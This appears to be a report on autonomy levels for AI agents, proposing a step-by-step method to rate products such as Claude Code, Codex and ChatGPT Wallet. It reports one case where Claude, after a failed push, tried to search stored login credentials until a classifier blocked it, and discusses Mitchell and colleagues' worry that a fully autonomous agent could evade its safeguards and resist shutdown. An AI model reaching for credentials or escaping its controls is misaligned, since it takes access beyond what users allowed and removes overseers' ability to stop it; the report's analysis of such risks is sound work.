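Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an arrangement in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it. An auditor could use the same arrangement to investigate questions that the company hadn't chosen. But the company would still control the collection, so the auditor would need a way to check that nothing was missing. For coding agents, public logs like those in *SWE-chat* could provide a partial check.

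## Is a higher level better?

There is a fairly strong argument for moving through crawl, walk and run in order when mistakes are serious, but a much weaker one for treating run as a general goal. The metaphor implies that products must take the steps in order and that run is the goal. It makes Anthropic's decision to move Claude Code's default from walk to run sound like progress, because a child who can run has no reason to go back to crawling.

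### The argument for climbing in stages

The best reason to start at a low level is that each stage can produce evidence about the next. At the walk level, the travel product proposes a purchase, and the traveller approves or refuses it. A wrong proposal takes the traveller a few seconds to refuse, and the developer learns what the product would have bought by itself. If travellers carefully check 300 proposed bookings and find no mistakes, the developer can be about 95% confident that the product gets fewer than 1% of similar bookings wrong. If they check only 30 and find no mistakes, the developer can be equally confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. A run-level product would produce the same evidence, but its customers would have to pay for the wrong bookings.

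OpenAI is taking this approach with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents, called "dots", pay for things. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). This puts the wallet at walk. OpenAI is at first offering it only to Pro subscribers in the US (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The company expects that users will later delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Luke Gebb of American Express, a partner in the project, thinks it makes sense to "start it in a contained environment, and then keep rolling from there" (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026).

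This kind of evidence has limits. Approvals add nothing to it when users don't read what they approve, and Claude Code's users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. A record from one level also covers only part of what a product does at the next. A crawl-level product can show that it picks good flights, but not that it types passengers' names correctly. A walk-level product may never have dealt with a declined card while its user was asleep. The record loses much of its value when the developer changes the model.

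The argument doesn't require three steps either. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, Yoon (2026) describes how an engineer at the software company PostHog used an agent to rewrite the program that interprets every database query there. The engineer barely read the new code, because an automatic check showed whether its output was right. PostHog ran the new program in "shadow mode", where it handled real queries without affecting the results, and then switched to it gradually. The rollout was staged, but nobody had to approve the agent's edits one by one.

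The argument supports requiring evidence, from any source, before giving a product more independence. By the same reasoning, a product whose record gets worse should move to a lower level, as Claude Code does when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

### Choosing a level for the task

Even a very good record may not justify a higher level. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice and hold that less autonomy can suit expert or high-stakes work. A lawyer who will have to defend a contract in court may want to draft its main clauses personally, even if an agent could do it well. ExxonMobil keeps its engineering system at crawl because mistakes there are very hard to undo.

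Yoon's guide for programmers turns this into a rule. Before handing over a task, the programmer asks whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. The two answers give four cases.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Level 3, "self-driving mode": the agent works unsupervised | Level 2, "agent delegation": the agent does the work, and a final safety check comes before it takes effect |
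| **Hard to check** | Level 1, "human-in-the-loop": a person judges the agent's drafts | Level 0, "agent as assistant": the agent advises or completes lines, and a person does the work |

The query program is Yoon's example of Level 2. For Level 0, Yoon describes a change to PostHog's feature flags, the switches that turn features on or off for particular customers. The old code contained an assumption that affected every flag indirectly, so a text search couldn't find all the places that relied on it. A mistake would have reached live customers. The engineer therefore did the core of the migration by hand and gave agents the less critical job of copying the new logic into PostHog's kits for JavaScript, PHP and other languages. The project was at two levels at once, which would be hard to explain if the level depended on how far the agent had progressed.

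The example for Level 1 is a change that made some code easier for people to read. No test can measure readability, but the code stays in draft until a person accepts it, so if an attempt is bad, the person can just ask for another. Yoon finds few tasks at Level 3 so far, and most of them are small.

The rule also works for flights. A traveller can easily check the fare, date and name against the original request. If the ticket is non-refundable, the purchase is at Level 2, and the product should stop at the payment page. If the airline gives full refunds, the product can buy the ticket and let the traveller check it later. The same product would operate at the walk level for one ticket and the run level for the other.

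The answers to Yoon's two questions depend partly on the level. The readability change is easy to undo only because a person has to accept it. If the agent could put its edits straight into the live product, the same change might be hard to undo. The ranking of the middle levels is also debatable. Yoon puts work that is easy to check but hard to undo above work that is hard to check but easy to undo. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcome could reasonably reverse that order.

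Yoon also writes that the right amount of trust has "nothing to do with the model, and everything to do with the *task*". This is too strong, since Yoon expects better models to take over more of the checking, which would make more tasks easy to check. Yoon does encourage engineers to move up, and gives advice at each of the lower levels on how to "level up", for example by splitting a task into smaller pieces or by replacing a person's approval with limits written in code. But on this view the engineer changes the task until more autonomy is safe, and leaves it at its current level if it can't be changed in that way.

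### Two scales for shopping

Shopping has its own scales, and at least one comes with a warning against treating it as a ladder. In their annual letter for 2025, Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, divided "agentic commerce" into five levels. *Stripe's 5 Levels of Agentic Commerce*, by ATXP, a start-up in which Stripe has invested, goes through each of them. McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce* has six levels, starting at 0.

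| Level | Stripe | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Programmed convenience: subscriptions and scheduled refills |
| 1 | Eliminating web forms: the agent types and clicks "buy", and the person does the deciding | Assist: the agent compares products but prepares no basket |
| 2 | Descriptive search: the shopper describes a situation instead of typing keywords | Assemble: the agent prepares a basket that is ready to buy |
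| 3 | Persistence: the agent remembers preferences, and the person still decides | Authorize: the agent buys within set limits and asks about anything outside them |
| 4 | Delegation: the agent chooses and buys within a budget | Autonomize: the agent pursues a standing goal, such as keeping household essentials under $300 a month |
| 5 | Anticipation: the agent buys without a request | Networked autonomy: agents negotiate with one another |

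Autonomy doesn't rise steadily with level on either scale. Stripe's first level counts as walk because the software places the order. The next two levels improve the agent's understanding of the shopper, and a product could have both features without ever buying anything. McKinsey's lowest level is a subscription that charges the customer every month without asking, while products at the next two levels wait for the shopper to check out. McKinsey puts subscriptions at the bottom because they follow fixed rules and ignore circumstances.

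The level numbers also don't match across scales. An agent that buys shoes once the price falls below $80 is at Level 3 on McKinsey's scale but closer to Level 4 on Stripe's. ChatGPT Wallet falls between McKinsey's Levels 2 and 3, because the agent makes the payments but the shopper has to approve each one.

McKinsey calls its model "a curve rather than a ladder". Its levels describe what agents can technically do, but how much shoppers delegate also depends on trust and the kind of purchase. Trust grows as people see agents perform reliably, as in the staged argument. Some kinds of purchase have a "ceiling of delegation" that greater reliability won't raise.

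McKinsey expects people to delegate buying groceries and detergent almost completely, since few shoppers care how those get into the basket. In travel, an agent might plan the trip and watch for disruptions but let the user choose between a cheaper flight and a more comfortable one. Someone buying a luxury handbag might have an agent study resale prices but insist on choosing and buying the bag themselves, which McKinsey attributes to identity, emotion and the fear of regret.

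The handbag is the clearest example of why run isn't always the goal. Yoon's rule would allow more autonomy if the shop accepted returns and the buyer could easily tell whether the bag was the right one. But a buyer who enjoys choosing would lose that pleasure even if the agent made no mistakes.

McKinsey offers little evidence for where the ceilings are. Its only figure on what shoppers actually delegate is for Subscribe & Save, the simplest kind of automation, which about 23% of US Amazon shoppers had an active order with in 2024. The ceilings are plausible predictions, but people's willingness to delegate could change as they get used to agents.

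### What has launched and what has gone

The Collisons placed the industry low on their own scale. "Today, the industry is hovering on the edge of levels 1 and 2," they wrote, according to Payments Dive, a trade publication. They also thought enthusiasts had overhyped agentic commerce too early. Stripe sells payment tools for agents, so it had little reason to understate progress.

The biggest experiment at the time was Instant Checkout, which OpenAI had announced in September 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*). It let shoppers confirm delivery details and pay a merchant without leaving ChatGPT. It reached the walk level at most, because the shopper still chose the product and decided to buy it.

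Walmart offered about 200,000 products this way from November 2025, according to Albu (2026) in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. The conversion rate, the share of shoppers who bought, was about three times lower than when they clicked through to Walmart's website. Etsy also saw few sales, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). OpenAI removed the feature on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, and focused on helping people find and compare products.

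ChatGPT's main shopping feature therefore went back from roughly walk to crawl, and returned to walk with the wallet in November. The retreat seems to have been about what shoppers and retailers wanted rather than about reliability. A Walmart executive told Wired that customers wanted everything in one box and feared getting five if they paid for each item separately. Retailers also missed their loyalty schemes and promotions, and many wanted to keep control of their customers. Walmart's figures compare two ways to pay, not two amounts of delegation, so they are weak evidence of whether shoppers would trust an agent to choose. But they do show that a product can get worse for its users when it takes over a step they were happy to do themselves.

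Gap drew a different conclusion, saying in March 2026 that it would sell its clothes directly within Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). But Instacart told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders came directly through AI agents. PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that in June an executive at the payments company Adyen still described the industry as barely off zero.

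Amazon has gone further with its own assistant. *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* (Godwin, 2026) explains how customers can have Amazon track a product's price and buy it automatically in a sale. On the working definitions, this is "run" for a single item. It looks like McKinsey's Level 3, but a simple price rule could do the same, so a product can reach that level without being able to assemble a decent basket. By October, Alexa for Shopping could also handle more than 100 kinds of task, including skipping a subscription delivery and changing where a driver leaves a package, according to *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026). These additions increase the assistant's agency, but not necessarily its autonomy.

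An agent's level can also depend on companies that have no part in making it. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said on November 11, 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets. Inquisitr lists Delta among the companies with similar bans. On United's website, the run-level travel product could no longer buy the flight from Boston, no matter how good its record was or what its user allowed. It could only recommend a flight, which would put it at the crawl level. OpenAI warns that a shop's fraud checks may also reject legitimate purchases by agents.

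By late 2026, one shopping product bought one item automatically, another required a face scan for every order, and some shops refused agents entirely. A single level for "the industry", like an average, doesn't show these differences.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top level, which are fully autonomous. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance.

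They collected claims about agents from research, surveys, marketing and news, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they asked what happens as people hand over more control. They found benefits as well as risks for some values. Efficiency is one of these, because an accurate agent that needs less guidance gets more done. They also found that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. At the lower levels, a model's mistake might lead it to pick the wrong tool, while over many steps one mistake can lead to another.

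At the highest level, an agent that can write any code might create a process that gets around its own safeguards. Actions that are harmless one at a time might also combine into something dangerous. If people can no longer stop the agent, they can't correct any of its other errors. Mitchell and colleagues point to 1980, when US computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people caught the error by comparing different warning systems. They see no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify such risks, and prefer systems over which people keep some control.

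They consider the objection that fully autonomous AI could help solve global problems such as hunger, or offset human error, and respond that people should keep some control over even a very advanced AI. This response is reasonable, since nothing in the objection explains why solving hunger would require an agent that nobody can stop.

A stronger objection is that Mitchell and colleagues compare the agent with an ideal supervisor. Real supervisors get tired, approve things they haven't read, and sometimes react too slowly to catch a problem. Showing that risk rises with autonomy therefore doesn't show that less autonomy is safer overall, particularly as some benefits rise too. The paper lists the benefits and risks but doesn't measure them. Comparison with a second, independent system helped catch the error in 1980, and software could make such a comparison as well.

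This objection is strongest against the claim that each extra degree of autonomy makes people less safe, and weaker against the conclusion about the top level. Even a careless supervisor can switch an agent off after noticing a problem, but an agent that has escaped its constraints may be impossible to switch off. When the possible harm is that severe and permanent, it is reasonable to ask those who want to build such an agent to show that it is safe.

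The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title might suggest. An agent that orders less than $120 of groceries every Friday without asking is at the run level, but it works within limits its owner set. Someone could agree with every step of the paper's argument and still want that agent.

Limiting what an agent can access sometimes protects users better than adding another approval. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that buy things autonomously, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent never gets the real card number. After the user approves, the payment network issues a substitute number that works for one purchase. If OpenAI later removes the approval for small orders, similar substitutes could still stop an agent from emptying the account, as long as the spending limits hold.

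### Older criticism from robotics and defence

Engineers who work on robots and weapons objected to autonomy levels long before companies applied them to chatbots. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board recommended that the Defense Department adopt a framework with three facets, including scope of control. According to *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), the board defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". By this definition, autonomy belongs to an action, not a whole machine. A drone might land by itself but leave all routing decisions to a pilot, and a single level for the drone would hide that difference.

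FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* reports that the board wanted the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". But the board saw the value of such systems in extending what people can do, not in replacing them directly.

A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues criticised levels more directly in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. Two of their seven myths are that autonomy has clearly separated levels and that it is a single dimension. In *The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, Clark summarises their point that autonomy has at least two dimensions: how well a machine copes without help, and how free it is from other people's control. The OpenClaw agents had more freedom than they could cope with, while ExxonMobil's data system is closer to the opposite.

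Bradshaw and colleagues also rejected two myths about the top of the scale: that full autonomy removes the need for people to collaborate with a machine, and that full autonomy is always desirable. Critics of the driving levels have made a related complaint. The magazine Technology and Society says that a scheme that "points in one direction and says nothing about the desirability of the destination" is a poor roadmap.

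Most of this carries over to software. A product can be free to act without being competent, and its features can be at different levels. Even at the run level, people still have to do some things, such as setting the grocery budget and returning the wrong shoes.

The complaint about unclear boundaries applies less fully to software. A robot's ability to work alone can change with the terrain or a lost radio signal, so its level may change from one minute to the next. Some software boundaries are sharper. For example, a rater can test whether a locked payment tool stops a purchase. The boundary is less clear when the agent itself decides which actions need approval.

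The criticism of levels as a roadmap applies only to people who use them that way. Mitchell and colleagues, who want nobody to reach the top of their scale, still recommend that developers and users adopt clear levels, because vague talk of "agents" leaves people unsure what a system can do and what its risks are. The Collisons also used their levels to calm expectations by breaking a utopian picture of shopping into small steps. For these purposes, the levels only have to separate products that behave differently. A shopper who learns that a product is at the run level knows to set a spending limit before using it, and can still decide to choose the handbag in person.

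## How can a product be placed, step by step?

A "run" rating helps a shopper set a spending limit only if the rater looked at the version and mode the shopper will use. The seven steps below produce a level for one task in one mode, along with the evidence another person would need to check it. They combine methods and warnings from the published scales, but the combination is original to this report and not an established standard.

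1. Fix the product, version, mode, task and date. Give the task an end point, such as opening a pull request.
2. List what the product can read, change, send and spend in that mode. Include indirect powers. A coding agent with no payment feature may still be able to run a command that rents a server.
3. Record who starts the work and who chooses each next step. A person, a timer or an event can start it, and a person, a model or a fixed script can choose the steps.
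4. Record which actions need the user's approval by default, which of these approval gates can be switched off, and who can do it.
5. Check whether the user can pause the product, edit its work or take over.
6. Run a few harmless tasks and log every request for input.
7. Report the default level, the highest level available, the evidence and the confidence.

### Collecting the evidence

A rater can get the first step wrong by relying on an outdated page. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering article from March, says that Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic changed that default in August but left the sentence in when it updated the page on October 18. A rater who relied on the article would have placed the default one level too low.

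A list of actions to look for helps with the second and fourth steps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives examples of actions that may need extra review: sending emails, messages, comments or invitations; creating, editing or deleting files and records; changing account, access or security settings; buying things; and sharing sensitive personal information. Publishing belongs on the list too.

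The name of a mode doesn't show which gates are active. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most commands, but users can write rules that approve some in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written such a rule for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% had pre-approved programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so a user who has one may face fewer checks in Manual mode than in auto mode.

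Raters should also separate gates, which the software enforces, from requests to the model. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Writing "never delete anything" in a prompt affects what the model tries to do, but it doesn't block deletions.

The tests in step 6 should be harmless but not trivial. A rater can have an email product write to the rater's own second account, or give a coding agent a project copy that contains no real data or passwords. A handful of ordinary tasks can miss a gate. If a product asks for approval in one task out of five, five tasks have about a one-in-three chance of passing without a request (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Each test should therefore include the action most likely to make the product stop.

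For every stop, the log should record whether the product stopped for permission, a preference or missing information, and what it did if nobody answered. Osmani suggests also tracking how many actions an agent takes per instruction and how often it asks for clarification. These figures help compare modes, but they don't determine the level. A team that already uses the product can start by reviewing its last ten tasks, as Osmani suggests, and noting for each one how much autonomy the agent had, how easily the team could have undone the work and what evidence showed that it was right.

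Confidence in a level is high if current documentation and a hands-on test both support it, medium if only one does, and low if the evidence is secondhand or more than six months old. The six-month limit is arbitrary, but Claude Code's default changed twice in less time than that.

### The decision rule

Two questions turn the answers into a level.

1. In this mode, does the product itself take any step that changes something outside the conversation? If not, it is at crawl.
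2. If it does, and the task goes as expected, must the product wait for the user's permission or direction before it can finish? If so, it is at walk. If not, it is at run.

The second question is only whether the product has to wait. It leaves out the word "consequential" because raters interpret that word differently. The condition "as expected" keeps a rare problem, such as a declined card, from lowering the level. Pausing to clarify the request before work starts doesn't count as waiting, but pausing for approval of a finished plan does, because the user is then deciding on steps the product chose.

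As with the one-click email, a button counts as an approval gate only if it lets the product continue with its own task.

| When the answers conflict | What to do |
|---|---|
| The product asks before some actions but not others | Count only the stops that this task would meet, and list what goes ahead without approval |
| The documentation and the test disagree | Follow the test, lower the confidence and report both |
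| The same test gives different results | Report the higher level and how often it occurred |
| Another program approves the action | Rate it run, because the user doesn't have to be there |
| The product acts unless the user objects in time | Rate it run, because the product doesn't wait for permission |
| The product refuses an action instead of asking | Rate the tasks it can still finish, and record the others as out of reach |

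When results vary, reporting the higher level is safer. A user who expects the product to stop may lose money if it doesn't, while an unexpected stop takes only a few minutes.

The rule also settles some cases by convention. A research mode that only reads is at crawl, however long it works alone, but its rating should mention that it completes the research without help. A pause button doesn't lower a product's level, because the product doesn't wait for anyone to press it. The rater still records the button in step 5, since it affects how quickly a user can stop a mistake.

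### Claude Code in its default and most permissive modes

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, push the fix to a new branch and open a pull request. Pushing uploads the changes to the project's shared copy, and a branch keeps them separate from the main code. The placement covers interactive terminal sessions in version 2.1.283 or later, as Anthropic documented them in early December 2026.

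The version matters because the August change of default covered only some plans. Anthropic made auto mode the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a Chinese-language beginners' guide, dates that update to September 25, and *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default three days later. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

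Sessions start in Manual mode instead if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or if the model is an older one that doesn't support auto mode. Scripts that run Claude Code without a person present also start in Manual mode. Nobody can answer a prompt there, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for it in advance.

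Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. The levels in the last column apply the decision rule to the pull request task.

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reads files and runs commands to explore the project, but doesn't edit the code | Crawl |
| Manual | Reads files | Walk |
| Accept edits | Also edits project files and runs common file commands | Walk |
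| Auto | Does whatever a classifier, a second AI model, allows | Run |
| Don't ask | Uses only tools approved in advance, and refuses the rest | Run, if those tools are enough |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Run |

Plan mode is at crawl only until the programmer accepts the plan. One option is to approve it and continue in auto mode, which takes the session directly from crawl to run.

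For step 2, Claude Code can read files anywhere on the computer, although in auto mode it asks permission the first time it uses its file-reading tools outside the project. It can edit files, run commands, install software that the project lists and send code to the shared copy. It can also spend money indirectly, for example by starting a rented server. For step 3, the programmer starts this task, and the model chooses what to do next. In auto mode, Anthropic also encourages the model to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the request calls for them.

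The gates in step 4 differ much more between the two modes than the levels do.

| Action | Auto mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an ordinary project file | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Run the tests | Goes ahead if the classifier allows it | Goes ahead |
| Push the fix and open the pull request | Goes ahead unless the classifier finds a problem, such as a password in the code | Goes ahead |
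| Put the fix on a live service | The classifier blocks it by default | Goes ahead |
| Delete the user's whole home folder | Asks the user, then refuses after two minutes without an answer | The same, unless the user has turned this prompt off |

Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access. Users have to enable it when they start the program, and an administrator can forbid it. A user's "deny" rules still block actions, as they do in every mode, and "ask" rules still make Claude Code stop for permission.

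Step 5 concerns control during the work. The programmer can interrupt, edit the files directly or switch modes with a keyboard shortcut. They can also set limits in conversation. If they write "don't push" in auto mode, the classifier blocks pushes until they lift the limit. But the classifier checks the conversation for the limit each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Bypass mode has no classifier, so only a deny rule would reliably stop the push.

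This placement omits step 6 because it relies on documentation rather than a hands-on test. Users' reports are a partial substitute. One user, timwei, asked Claude to push an article to GitHub, and the push failed. Claude then tried to search the login details stored on the computer, but auto mode blocked it, so Claude stopped and gave timwei two commands to run. Under the decision rule, this handover doesn't lower the level, because it followed a failure. Such blocks are fairly common, though. According to Anthropic's August article, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May had included at least one.

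The report for step 7 could read as follows:

> On December 5, 2026, Claude Code (version 2.1.283 or later, in an interactive terminal session) is placed at "run" for the task of fixing a failing test and opening a pull request. This level applies to both its default, auto mode, and its highest available setting, bypass mode. It edits files, runs commands and uploads code without the user's approval, although a classifier can block an action in auto mode. The placement is based on Anthropic's documentation, without a hands-on test, and has medium confidence.

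### Two ways to dispute that rating

A rater could reasonably object that auto mode still has an approval gate, with a classifier in place of the user. An Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers gives this objection some support. Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

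The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even if the results hold elsewhere, they show which check catches more dangerous commands, not whether the user has to be present. A rater who counts a classifier as the approver should move the default to walk and state that choice, because it would change the rating of every product with an automated reviewer.

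The other dispute is about the task. If the task ends with the fix on a live service, auto mode's level depends partly on how the programmer words the request. After "fix this and get it to customers", the classifier would probably block the final step until the programmer approved it, which puts auto mode at walk. If the first message names the deployment and its exact target, the classifier can treat that as approval and the agent may finish without stopping, which puts it at run. Bypass mode is at run either way. Two raters could disagree because they phrased the same job differently, so they should keep the exact wording of each test.

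OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sets its gates by location. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, documentation from about May 2026, the recommended setting for version-controlled projects lets Codex edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but it must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Pushing code requires the network, so Codex would be at walk for the pull request task and at run for a task that ends with a fix on the programmer's computer. Users can instead send eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent, or turn off all approvals and restrictions with one option. Either change could move Codex to run for the pull request task. Confidence in the default is low because the documentation is over six months old.

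### Five more products

The placements below follow the same rule. None of them includes the hands-on test in step 6, so none has high confidence.

| Product | Task | Default | Highest | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot inline suggestions | Complete a function | Crawl | Crawl | Makers' documentation, December 2026 | Medium |
| ChatGPT with a connected email account | Send an email | Walk | Run | Maker's documentation, December 2026 | Medium |
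| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Book a hotel room | Walk | Unknown | Another company's description, from July 2026 or later | Low |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Buy an item | Walk | Walk | Maker's announcement, November 2026 | Medium |
| HubSpot Breeze agent | Respond to a change in a customer record | Walk | Run | Independent index, December 2025 | Low |

Copilot's inline suggestions are the easiest to place. Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* says that Copilot shows dimmed text at the cursor, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key or dismisses with Escape. Copilot can also suggest the next edit elsewhere in the file, such as renaming a variable everywhere else after the programmer renames it once. GitHub's *Application card* confirms that no code changes unless the user accepts a suggestion.

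Each change is still the programmer's own edit, even if someone who presses Tab twenty times in a row may feel as if Copilot is doing the work. A setting that applied the follow-up edits automatically would move the feature past crawl. The crawl rating doesn't cover Copilot's coding agent.

ChatGPT is at crawl when it only answers questions, and a rater who takes that as its default task would change the second row. With a connected app, the level depends on a permission setting. OpenAI's help page lists four:

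- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads from the app or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** It asks only before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** Higher-risk actions may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- **Allow all actions:** It doesn't ask for further approval of the actions it supports.

OpenAI doesn't specify there which setting a new user starts with. This probably makes little difference for sending an email, because the standard account-wide menu offers only the first three settings, and OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need additional review. The fourth setting may be available for a single app or account, so the product's highest level is run. Some approval cards also have an "Always allow" button, which lets a user move one connected account from walk to run during a conversation. Members of employer-managed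 workspaces don't get this button.

The default would be placed at "run" if a test showed that "Allow low-risk actions" was the starting setting and that ChatGPT treated an ordinary email as low-risk. The rule for text messages is stricter. *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (iClarified, August 2026) reported that ChatGPT for Mac needed approval for each text message it sent.

OpenAI's dots need their own rating, separate from those of the company's other products. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer. Users give them goals and set rules for what they may do alone, and a separate check runs before they act. A dot whose rules let it answer routine emails alone would rate as "run" for that task.

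The browser placement rests on the weakest evidence about a current product. According to the software company Spur, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's agent mode with ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026. Work uses a browser in the cloud when a task needs a website, pauses for the user to sign in, and asks before making bookings or payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes similar gates in the earlier product, but OpenAI may have changed them when it replaced that product, so this is only weak support.

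If Work's browser completed even one hotel booking without requesting approval, it would move to "run". A rater shouldn't fill the gap with the AI Agent Index's range for browser agents, because individual products can fall outside it.

The rating also doesn't cover every OpenAI product that uses a browser. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) reports that since October an extension has been able to fill in forms and send messages in tabs the user already has open. The extension is past crawl, and would rate as walk or run depending on whether it waits for permission before sending a message. Because it works in the user's own browser, it may also have access to accounts the user is already signed in to, which a rater should record in step 2.

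ChatGPT Wallet is at walk because the agent makes each payment only after the user confirms it. The decision rule gives walk even when the user has already chosen the item and the shop, though some raters might prefer crawl in that case because little remains except payment. If OpenAI introduces the delegated purchases it has planned, the product's highest level will become run, but its default level will change only if delegation is on for new users.

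The HubSpot Breeze placement relies on evidence from the AI Agent Index that is almost a year old, so HubSpot may have since changed the default approvals. Coding products now have event triggers too. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* explains how to turn on automatic reviews, which let Codex start when a colleague proposes a change. If Codex posts its review without waiting for anyone, it is at the run level for that task, because the review is a message to other people.

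A trigger determines only what starts the work, so an agent that is triggered at 3 a.m., drafts a reply to a customer and waits for someone to approve it is still at walk. A reasonable rater could disagree and put Breeze's default at run, arguing that an event-triggered agent is designed to work unattended. To update the rating, a HubSpot customer could create a new agent for a made-up customer record, leave every setting alone, change the record and see whether the agent waits for approval.
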